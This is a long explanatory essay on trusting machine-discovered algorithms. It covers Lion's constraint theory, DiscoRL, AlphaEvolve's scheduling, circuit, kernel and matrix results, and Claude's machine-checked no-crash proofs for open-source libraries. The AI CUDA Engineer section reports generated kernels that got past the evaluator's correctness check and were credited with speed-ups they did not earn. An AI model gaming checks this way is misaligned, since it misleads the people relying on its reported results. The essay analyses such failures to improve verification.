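The explanation for having two constants is better supported. A small β1 gives the current gradient more weight in the step, while a large β2 keeps a long history of gradients in the momentum. The team tried versions with a single constant for both purposes, and these did worse than Lion and usually worse than AdamW. This shows that both constants are needed, but not how to set them for a new kind of network.

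### Lion as constrained optimization

A more definite account came from the University of Texas at Austin. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, showed that Lion minimises the loss subject to a limit on every weight, which must lie between −1/λ and 1/λ. The limit is easy to see if one rearranges the update:

```
w  ←  (1 − ηλ)·w + ηλ·(−sign(c)/λ)
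```

The new weight is an average of the old weight and either 1/λ or −1/λ (or zero, if c is exactly zero), and the old weight counts for nearly all of the average. An average of two numbers in the range from −1/λ to 1/λ is also in that range, so a weight that starts there stays there. A weight that starts outside the range moves closer to it at every step. No limit of this kind was specified in the search.

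*Lions and Muons* identifies Lion as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical procedure for constrained problems, adapted to noisy gradients. The method repeatedly finds the point in the allowed region that lies farthest in the direction opposite the gradient, and moves a little way towards it. For Lion the region is a box, and the signs determine which corner Lion moves towards.

People can check the theory's predictions. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran Lion on the function (x − 1.5)² + y², which is lowest at x = 1.5. The limit 1/λ excludes that point once λ exceeds two-thirds, and the final loss began to rise at about λ = 0.6. They also trained an image network with λ = 10, and all its weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps. With no weight decay, the weights kept growing.

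A proof checker could also confirm the limit, but as a specification it requires almost nothing. A rule that learned nothing, because it ignored the gradients and only shrank every weight, would still satisfy it.

Proofs of convergence are more demanding, but they too prove less than users want. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches a point where the gradient is zero, at the same rate as stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on batches). The Google team had left that method out of most comparisons because it did worse than AdamW, so matching its rate does not explain why anyone would prefer Lion. The version of the theorem for unconstrained problems also requires ηλ to be at most 1/(2K), where K is the number of steps. At the Google team's settings for one image model, η = 0.0001 and λ = 10, that allows 500 steps, but the training ran for about 90,000.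 The 2024 paper also proves a matching rate for the constrained problem, as *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) notes.

### Using the theory to change the rule

The constraint theory is most useful to someone who wants to edit Lion. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies the decay only when the momentum is pushing a weight towards zero. This removes the limit of 1/λ on the size of the weights, because a weight that the gradients push outwards no longer decays. For a slightly simplified Lion, the paper's analysis shows that the altered rule minimises the ordinary loss with no constraint. A maintainer might mistake the change for a gentler version of the original decay.

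According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the sign function's abrupt jumps can cause convergence problems in some models, and one variant uses the smooth arctangent instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues had already worked out that replacing the sign with a continuous function adds a penalty on the weights to the loss. Making this change to fix a convergence problem therefore also changes which solution training is meant to reach.

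*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) and *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* extend the theory to Muon, an optimizer that did not come from a search and that treats the weights as matrices. Muon's limit of 1/λ applies to each matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix can stretch its input. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates between the two rules and uses the theory to explain how they work together. No entry of a matrix can exceed its largest singular value, so Muon's allowed region lies inside Lion's box, and a Muon step cannot take the weights out of the box.

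### What remains unexplained

For large language models, the limit often has no effect. The Google team trained a model with 7.5 billion weights using η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, which puts the limit at 100. Each step could push a weight outwards by at most 0.0001, or about 10 in total over the run's roughly 100,000 steps, so the limit cannot have affected the result.

A later benchmark, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), makes this more puzzling. It found that Lion did best on language models with a weight decay of about 0.6, which puts the limit on each weight's size at about 1.7, far above most weights in such models. It also found weight decay essential for every optimizer. In the constraint theory, weight decay either changes the solution by ruling out the one training would otherwise reach, or speeds up training by bringing outlying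 weights into the box. Neither applies when the weights are already well inside it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues base their proof on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls steadily as training proceeds. They found it by working backwards "with some guesswork". They can prove that it falls, but they acknowledge that they lack a physical intuition for why it has the form it does. They also don't know why a random search found a rule with so much theory behind it. It may be a coincidence, or the search space may have favoured such rules.

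### Lion outside the conditions of its discovery

The original experiments already showed that Lion's advantage depended on the network and the data. These are accuracies on ImageNet from Chen, Liang and colleagues:

| Network and training | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same, with heavily altered training images | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, an older design | 76.34% | 76.45% |

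The gain on ResNet-50 may be small because the search used only transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested a family of rules ranging from Lion to one that keeps the gradients' proportions. The rules closest to Lion worked best for a vision transformer and a language model, but the order was reversed on ResNet-50.

However, the conditions of a search don't reliably predict where the resulting optimizer will work best. Every candidate in the search was tested with batches of 64 examples, but on the vision transformer, Lion's best batch size was 4,096, compared with 256 for AdamW. With batches of about 32,000, Lion led AdamW by 2.5 percentage points. The team warns that Lion probably has no advantage with batches smaller than 64.

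Small batches might hurt because the sign of one batch's gradient can differ from the sign of the average. For example, if two batches in three give a weight a gradient of −1 and the third gives 5, the average gradient is 1, but most batches have a negative gradient. A rule that followed the sign of each batch would tend to move the weight the wrong way. Lion's momentum averages over many batches, which reduces the problem, and larger batches reduce it further.

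For language models, later evidence is less favourable than the first reports. The Google team found that Lion trained medium-sized models 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as AdamW on two academic datasets, and twice as fast on one of them with a model of 731 million weights. On a much larger internal dataset, Lion's loss was no better than that of Adafactor, a relative of AdamW that needs less memory. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers after tuning each one separately. On models with 130 million to 520 million weights, Lion was at most 5 percent slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but its disadvantage grew with model size, which is the opposite of the trend the Google team had seen.

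Tuning could explain some of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's speed on a small model by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe, and they attribute many reported speedups to weak baselines. But the Google team did tune AdamW's learning rate and weight decay, and the datasets also differed. It is therefore unclear how much of Lion's early lead was real, though Lion does use less memory.

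A separate search offers some support for Lion's central idea. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports an evolved rule that also uses signs but keeps parts of AdamW's scaling. The search scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps, so it is unclear whether the rule works for longer training. Both searches favour short runs, so they may share a bias. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, as the learning rate falls.

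### DiscoRL, a learning rule that nobody can read

Lion is readable because the Google team chose to search among short programs, partly so that people could analyse the results. This kind of search takes a lot of computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) puts Lion's search at about 30,000 evaluations per run, and leaves this kind of search out of its own experiments. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, each evaluation usually requires simulating a whole environment.

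DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, instead uses a neural network as the learning rule, as Oh, Farquhar and colleagues describe in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). The network takes in a record of what an agent did and what happened next, and outputs targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions. The team adjusted the network's weights according to how well populations of agents learned. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari video games, and several leading methods on benchmarks that were not used to discover it.

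A programmer can read the code that runs this network, but the code is general-purpose arithmetic. Everything specific to the rule is in the weights, so people have to study the rule by observing what it does. Oh and colleagues found that some of the agents' predictions, which nobody had assigned a meaning, carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how random the agent's future choices will be.

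Observations like these could lead to an explanation, but they don't yet help a maintainer much. The Google team could delete a line of Lion's program and see whether anything got worse, and others could rearrange the formula and find a limit that nobody had deliberately included. DiscoRL's rule has no lines to delete. If agents trained with it failed in a new environment, its developers could retrain the rule with that environment included, but they would struggle to say what had been wrong with the old rule.

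## AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer: code accepted on measured results

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, produces ordinary source code rather than network weights. A user supplies a starting program and a way of scoring it, and AlphaEvolve keeps rewriting the program to raise the score. Google has used the results in its data centres, in its chips and in training Gemini, the family of language models that powers AlphaEvolve. According to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026.

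### How AlphaEvolve searches

In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe the search as a loop. The user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluator, a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt with other high-scoring programs and their scores. A language model replies with edits, each giving a piece of code to find and its replacement. The evaluator runs the edited program, and AlphaEvolve stores the program with its scores for use in later prompts. The database favours high scores but also keeps a variety of programs, so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

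The search that found Lion changed program statements at random. A language model proposes much better edits, so AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of them and can spend 100 hours of computing time evaluating a single program. The model also writes comments that give reasons for its edits, but the evaluator scores only what the code does, so a wrong comment doesn't lower a program's score.

The results therefore depend on the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides it. The evaluator serves as a specification, but it usually tests programs on samples, which does not prove them correct. Writing a good evaluator can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

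The basis for accepting such code differed considerably across four of AlphaEvolve's results: a rule for assigning jobs to machines, a circuit in Google's AI chip (the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU), a setting for a kernel (a low-level routine that runs on such a chip), and a method for multiplying matrices.

| Result | What people can read | Basis for accepting it | Known reasons | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
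| Scheduling rule | A short formula | Simulation, then live measurement | Clear in part | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| TPU circuit | Standard chip-design code | Equivalence with the old circuit | Some bits were unnecessary | No published figure |
| Gemini kernel | Code for choosing block sizes | Timing on real chips | No published account | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% |
| 4×4 matrices | A list of 48 products | An exact identity | Symmetries found later | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |

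### A scheduling rule for data centres

When a job arrives at a Google data centre, a system called Borg has to choose a machine with enough free processors (CPUs) and memory. A poor choice can strand resources, because a machine with no memory left can't take another job even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine a score, and Borg picks the machine with the highest, while also weighing some other objectives. If c is the share of the machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, the rule is:

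```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

The last two terms are easy to explain. Their sum is 2 when c and m are equal and grows as they move apart, so a machine scores well if the job would use up its processors and memory at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory:

| Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
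| 4 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 | 2 CPUs, 56 GB |
| 16 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 | 14 CPUs, 56 GB |

The machine with 4 CPUs and 64 GB scores worst because it would be left with plenty of memory and few processors to use it. The other two are equally well balanced, and the emptier one scores best because c + m is smaller. This preference for emptier machines is harder to explain, because a common approach to packing problems does the opposite, filling nearly full containers first and saving the empty ones for large items. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads, which may well fully explain the preference.

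Even code this short is easy to misread. The program calls c and m `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, and "residual" normally means what is left over. Someone who took the names literally would conclude that the rule favours machines the job would nearly fill. A careful reader can also see that the formula divides by c and by m, so it is undefined for a job that requests no CPU or no memory, but can't tell from the code whether Borg ever receives such jobs.

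The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and the rule did better than the existing one. After Google installed it everywhere, measurements showed that it recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the rule had by then been in use for more than a year.

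Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve's code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If the mix of jobs changed and the gain disappeared, an engineer could read the formula and reasonably suspect that favoring empty machines was the cause.

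Accepting this rule based on its score was also fairly safe, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad ranking can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine without room for it.

### A circuit with fewer bits

AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit to reduce the circuit's area and power use. Google's engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found that some bits were unnecessary. Novikov and colleagues don't say which. As a simple example, two 8-bit numbers add up to at most 510, which fits in 9 bits. If a circuit sets aside a tenth bit for the sum, that bit is always 0, and removing it saves space without changing any result.

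The old circuit could serve as the specification here, which avoids most of the work of writing one, but any mistake in the old circuit will carry over to the new one. Chip designers have tools that can prove two circuits equivalent for every input. Novikov and colleagues say only that the change had to pass "robust verification methods" and that TPU designers confirmed it was correct. They also report that design tools that process the circuit at a later stage independently found the same saving. The finished chip may therefore have gained little or nothing, though engineers did get the improvement earlier and in Verilog, the language in which they write circuits.

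In 2025 Google DeepMind presented this use of Verilog as an advantage because it let engineers and AI work on the same text. The emphasis had changed by its 2026 progress report, *AlphaEvolve*, in which chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. Google's customers make similar remarks. According to Google Cloud, engineers at the payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of a large machine-learning pipeline using AlphaEvolve, which searched nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and found rewrites that "no engineer would have tried".

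A surprising design can still be readable, and engineers may come to understand it once they have seen it. But if it contradicts what experienced engineers expect, their approval after reading it is weaker evidence that it is correct. The equivalence check then matters more, particularly for a chip, which nobody can edit after manufacture.

### A faster kernel for training Gemini

The matrices in a large language model are too big for a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel that multiplies them splits the work into blocks called tiles. Small tiles increase the time spent moving data, but tiles that are too large don't fit in that memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip and compiler. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule.

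The evaluator timed each proposed rule on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search and kept the rest to test whether the resulting rule generalized. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5 percent of training time. Novikov and colleagues add that the search took days, compared with months for engineers.

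The AlphaEvolve paper says the kernel stays correct by construction, because AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes and not the multiplication itself. This is true of the mathematics, but a different tile size can change the order in which a computer adds numbers and so alter the last digits of the result. The paper doesn't explain why the new rule chooses better tiles. The rule affects little besides speed, which anyone at Google can measure again, so an explanation may not be worth much effort until somebody has to adapt the rule to a new chip.

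Google used stricter checks when AlphaEvolve's edits could introduce more serious errors. In another project, AlphaEvolve edited the compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a kernel central to most language models. Developers normally inspect such code only for debugging. Because the edits could change the calculation itself, the team compared every proposal with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. That kernel ran 32 percent faster.

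### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of smaller matrices and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1.

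These methods multiply sums of entries, and then combine the products so that the unwanted parts cancel. In Strassen's method, for example, two of the seven products are:

```
p = a11·(b12 − b22)
q = (a11 + a12)·b22
```

Adding p and q cancels a11·b22 and leaves a11·b12 + a12·b22, which is the top right entry of the answer. The new method has 48 such products. A computer can check it by expanding them and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. The comparison covers 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, one for each combination of an entry from each input matrix and an entry from the answer. Of these coefficients, 64 must be 1 and the rest 0. The check is exact and takes moments, and the result holds for all matrices, so no further testing is needed. The specification is also about as good as one can be, because mathematicians agree on what matrix multiplication is.

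This check makes it unnecessary to trust the search. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, rather than writing the method directly. One version of that program, which Novikov and colleagues print, contains some dubious code. One edit makes the initial random values much smaller, although the comment beside it is "Increase scale slightly for better exploration". The comment is probably left over from an intermediate version. Another part is meant to push numbers towards multiples of one half, but it uses the smaller of the errors in the real and imaginary parts, so it calculates an error of zero for 0.5 + 0.3i. These details would matter if engineers had to maintain the program, but it was good enough for finding a method that people can check independently.

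The claim that the method was new needed more careful checking than the method itself. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a method published by Winograd in 1968 also takes 48 multiplications, and one by Waksman in 1970 takes 46. Both work only if ab = ba for the entries, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices. They therefore can't be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, using AlphaEvolve's method at every level takes about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's, but many more additions. MaplePrimes counts 1,264 additions for a 4×4 product against 318 for Strassen's, before any optimisation, and adds that the ordinary method is usually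 fastest in practice because it makes better use of memory.

The method came without an explanation, and mathematicians have since supplied part of one. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

```
(U⁻¹·A·V) · (V⁻¹·B·W) = U⁻¹·(A·B)·W
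```

Therefore, if one transforms A and B, multiplies them by any correct method, and undoes the transformation, the whole procedure is a new correct method with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a choice of U, V and W that leaves only ordinary fractions. They also showed that 32 such transformations only rearrange AlphaEvolve's 48 products. Applying these transformations to one product generates 16 of the 48, and applying them to another generates the remaining 32, so the whole method follows from two products and a set of symmetries.

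This is real understanding, because people can use it to change the method without breaking it. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), the same three researchers used it to address rounding errors, which the exact identity doesn't cover, by searching the transformed versions for one that loses less precision. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, their bound on the error is about 11 times smaller than for their first version (leaving out constant factors), but the new version needs somewhat more arithmetic.

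But nobody knows whether 48 is the minimum or why the symmetries are there, and Dumas and colleagues say the second is true of such methods generally. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) puts the minimum between 34 and 48, and none of its 400 training runs from random starting points found a method with 48. In *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, Agarwal (2026) studied one of a family of related methods and proved that shortening it would require changing at least 13 of its 48 terms, so small changes can't reduce it to 47.

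### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a startup backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system much like AlphaEvolve. It used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. It started from operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and tried to make them faster. Sakana AI reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times across 250 tasks, with speed-ups of 381 and 147 times for two operations. The company published the kernels in an archive it described as "verified", which here meant that they had passed tests.

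Outside programmers ran and read the code, and within days they had shown the claims to be wrong. TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025) reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in the code. Sakana then confirmed that the evaluator was at fault, because in a number of cases a kernel could avoid the correctness check and get credit for work it had not done. In a statement of 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, the company thanked readers for testing its kernels and named one, who posts as main_horse, for finding the problem. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, an article on the original announcement, carries an update with the same admission.

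An error in an evaluator does more damage in a program search than in ordinary testing. Suppose a search produces 1,000 kernels, the best correct one is 1.5 times as fast as the original, and the evaluator wrongly scores one broken kernel as 100 times as fast. An auditor who read ten kernels at random would have a 1 percent chance of seeing the broken one. But the search would rank it first and then use it as a model for further kernels. This can happen without any intention to deceive if the evaluator has a gap and the search runs long enough to reach it.

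This also makes the largest errors easier to find, because they are at the top of the ranking. A speed-up of 381 times is suspicious when the median is 1.34. A kernel must read its inputs and write its outputs, so if moving the data takes a fifth of the original running time, no correct version that moves the same data at the same rate can be more than five times as fast. The Stanford researchers who maintain KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used, later published a guideline for checking whether claimed speeds make sense. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also tightens the tests and describes other ways generated code had passed the correctness checks without doing the task, such as calling an existing library to do the work.

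Sakana then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which runs each kernel in a wider range of situations. Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* says that existing benchmarks had loopholes and too little variety in their test conditions. Sakana also added language models that judge whether a kernel is correct before it goes on to the hardware tests, and reports that they identify incorrect kernels accurately. Every search therefore includes a kind of code review, rather than relying on volunteers to do it. This review doesn't prove that a kernel is correct, and a model that judges code may well have some of the same blind spots as the model that wrote it.

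### What outside readers could find

Sakana's critics could read the kernels and the evaluator and run them under their own conditions, which let them see that the score of 381 didn't reflect the work the kernel had done. The test results alone could not have revealed this, because the score didn't show how the kernel had achieved it, and running the same evaluator again would have produced the same score. The critics didn't need to understand every design decision in the kernels to find the problem.

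Readability helped only because somebody read the code, though, and the circumstances made that unusually likely. The claims were spectacular, the code was public, and many skilled people had a professional interest in fast kernels. A false 5 percent speed-up in a company's internal kernel would not attract such attention, and as AI systems write more code, people are less likely to read any given piece of it.

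AlphaEvolve's results also differ in how far outsiders can verify them. Anyone can check the 48 multiplications, or read the scheduling formula and work out which machines it prefers. But Google measured the savings of 0.7 percent of computing capacity and 1 percent of training time on its own systems, and outsiders cannot repeat those measurements.

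## Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries: verified by proofs too long to read

Sakana's broken kernels passed their tests because the evaluator had a gap. A proof avoids that kind of gap because it covers every allowed input, but proofs used to cost far too much for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI systems that easily find and exploit bugs. The company thinks the standard defences are no longer enough against such systems.

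The libraries are existing software, not AI-designed code. But the same method would work on code from an AI system, and the proofs themselves are machine-made and far too long for anyone to read.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests widely used open-source software by fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for failures. Each library has one or more entry points for fuzzing, short functions that pass a string of bytes to some part of the library, such as the routine that reads an XML file. A run fails if the program crashes, uses memory it isn't allowed to use, or violates an assertion, a condition the developers wrote into the code because it should always hold.

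An entry point is already most of a specification. It fixes which code runs, and the rules for failure fix what counts as an error. What remains is to replace a list of inputs with all of them:

```
Fuzz test:  the program exits normally on x1, on x2, on x3, ...
Theorem:    for every string of bytes x shorter than 64 MB,
            the program exits normally on x
```

The number of such strings has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the conversion from tests to theorems was automatic, and nobody had to write a separate specification for each library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications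 of targets for which Claude found no proof.

### Why the proofs are about compiled code

Developers read and write these libraries as source code, mostly in C, but Claude's proofs are about the machine code compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives reasons for verifying the compiled program instead of its source code. The proof doesn't have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs, as a proof about source code does. It also needs a smaller formal model, and one model of the processor works for programs in any language. Developers can keep their existing code instead of rewriting it in a language designed for proofs.

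The price is length. In C, the expression `a[i]` reads one number from an array. A compiler might turn it into three RISC-V instructions:

```
slli  t0, a1, 2
add   t0, a0, t0
lw    a2, 0(t0)
```

The first instruction multiplies i by 4, because each number takes up four bytes. The second adds the address where the array starts, and the third loads whatever is at the resulting address. The machine code doesn't mark that memory as an array or record its length. The proof has to establish that the address is permitted for every value i can have at that point, which usually depends on many other facts about how the program got there.

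OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions. The proof for one entry point with 391 lines of C has about 630,000 lines, or about 1,600 for each line of C. The whole collection has 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). At one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need about a working year to read the proof for the single entry point and nearly 300 years to read the whole collection.

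Working on compiled code also means that Claude verified something other than the C that people read. An overseer who reads the C and relies on the proof has to recompile it and check that the result matches the verified machine code byte for byte. Most computers that use these libraries have x86 or Arm processors, and compiling for those produces different machine code. The RISC-V proof is good evidence about those versions, because most crashes come from mistakes in the source, but it isn't a proof about them. Leip's own project is on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V and much more common.

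### Bugs that got in the way of a proof

A false theorem has no proof, so trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a way of finding out how it does. Suppose a file begins with an eight-byte header containing `len`, the length of the data that follows, and the program checks that everything fits:

```
if (len + 8 > size) return;
```

To show that the program stays inside the file, Claude would have to derive "len is at most size − 8" from "len + 8 is at most size". That step is trivial for ordinary whole numbers but invalid for 32-bit numbers, because the addition can overflow. If `len` is 4,294,967,290, adding 8 gives 2, so the check passes and the program tries to read about four gigabytes beyond the end of the file. Only eight values of `len` cause this, about one in 537 million. Fuzzers favour extreme values and would probably find this mistake, but their chances get much worse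 if several other conditions also have to hold. A proof has to cover every value of `len`, so it fails at this step however rare the bad values are.

OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of these, in the XML library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. When the project compared the two methods on seven planted bugs, random testing missed five and proof missed none.

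Seven bugs is a small sample, and whoever plants bugs chooses how hard they are to find. Still, the result for proof is hardly luck, because if a bug can crash the program on an allowed input, the theorem is false and a sound checker will reject every attempt to prove it. But a failed attempt doesn't show that there is a bug, since the theorem may be true and the proof too hard to find. An overseer can't easily tell whether an unproved target has a bug or is just hard to prove.

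Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the changed version. Users of the old version still have the bug until the library's maintainers accept the fix and release it.

### Why nobody has to read the proofs

Claude wrote its proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The process goes like this:

1. The theorem is fixed first, in Rocq's formal language.
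2. Claude writes a proof script, a series of commands such as one that splits the argument into two cases.
3. Rocq expands the script into a full formal proof, in which each step applies one basic rule of logic.
4. Rocq's kernel, which is its proof checker, goes through every step. If the kernel rejects one, Claude has to try again.
5. Rocq can list all the unproved assumptions on which the theorem depends, so anything that Claude assumed instead of proving will show up there.

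Claude's reliability doesn't matter because of the fourth step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) calls writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, since it does no harm if they "hallucinate nonsense" that the checker will reject. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code.

Two proofs of the same theorem establish the same fact, even if one takes ten thousand lines and the other takes three. A reader who found the long one ugly, or couldn't follow it, would have learned nothing about whether the library crashes. Programs are different, because two that pass the same tests may behave differently on the next input, so it is worth looking at how each one works.

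In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that proofs about programs would never earn the trust that proofs in mathematics do. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they said, because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and nobody would do that for long, dull proofs about software. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, returns to the objection at a time when engineers are enthusiastic about verification, partly because people don't fully understand programs written by AI.

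De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read the proofs, but wrong that this would be fatal, at least for establishing whether the theorem is true, because a checker can do that on its own. Mathematicians who read a proof also learn why the theorem holds, and often what else the idea is good for. A checker doesn't explain either of these, so the hole Gavran describes remains after the kernel accepts the proof.

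### What people still have to read

People still have to check the trusted base, which here has six parts:

| Part | What could be wrong with it |
|---|---|
| The entry point | It may call only part of the library, and the theorem doesn't cover the rest |
| The theorem | It may define a normal exit too loosely |
| The model of the processor | It may give the wrong effect for an instruction |
| The model of Linux | The real system may respond differently to a request for data or memory |
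| The conditions | Real programs may not meet them |
| Rocq's kernel | It may accept an invalid step |

The proofs hold only under fairly strict conditions. The program must run as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and must be a static binary, a single file that includes all the library code it needs. It must have a fixed amount of memory, and its input must be under 64 MB. A web server that handles a hundred requests at once breaks the first condition, and two threads that change the same data at the same moment can crash a library that never crashes in a single thread. OpenNET lists threads, libraries loaded separately while the program runs, and misbehaving hardware among the risks that remain.

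Mistakes in the models are also a practical concern. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system, on the RISC-V model adopted by the organisation responsible for the design, and found a bug in that model. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's report. A bug in a model can make a true theorem impossible to prove, which somebody will probably notice. It can also make a false theorem provable, and then nobody has a reason to look for the bug because the proof succeeds.

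Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks proofs about compiled code help but still leave a "huge" amount to trust, including the models of the machine and of Linux. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the property they verified. When verification was rare, results went through long peer review, and readers could assume the property was a serious one. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of verified software by a factor of perhaps a thousand, but the number of reviewers has not grown to match.

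The Anthropic project copes with this better than most would, because all 239 theorems have the same form and use the same kind of model. Once people have checked the shared parts, they only need to read the entry point for each further library. A project with a different specification for every program would not have this advantage. Anthropic has also published trusted components that were previously private and invited others to check them.

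### What "does not crash" leaves open

A program that ignores its input and stops at once satisfies the theorem, as does a decompressor that returns the wrong file or a login routine that accepts every password. This isn't much of a worry for code that people have used for years, since they would have noticed if a decompressor didn't work, and a guarantee against crashes usefully adds to what they already know.

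This worry is greater for new code and for the fixes. Often the easiest way to stop a crash is to reject the inputs that cause it, along with some valid ones. If an AI system writes both the fix and the proof, the proof can't show that the fix is reasonable. Someone has to read the fix, or at least run the library's other tests. A fix is usually a few lines long, and reading it is a much better use of a person's time than reading the proof.

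Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from the same research team, deals with the errors that remain. Logic bugs occur when software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The team tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest ones worked best. Unlike a proof, these methods can't show that no bugs are left.

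Proving more requires a specification that covers more. OpenNET describes two attempts. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This proof rules out far more than crashes. However, RFC 1950 is written in English, so somebody has to translate it into formal language, and people have to trust the translation too.

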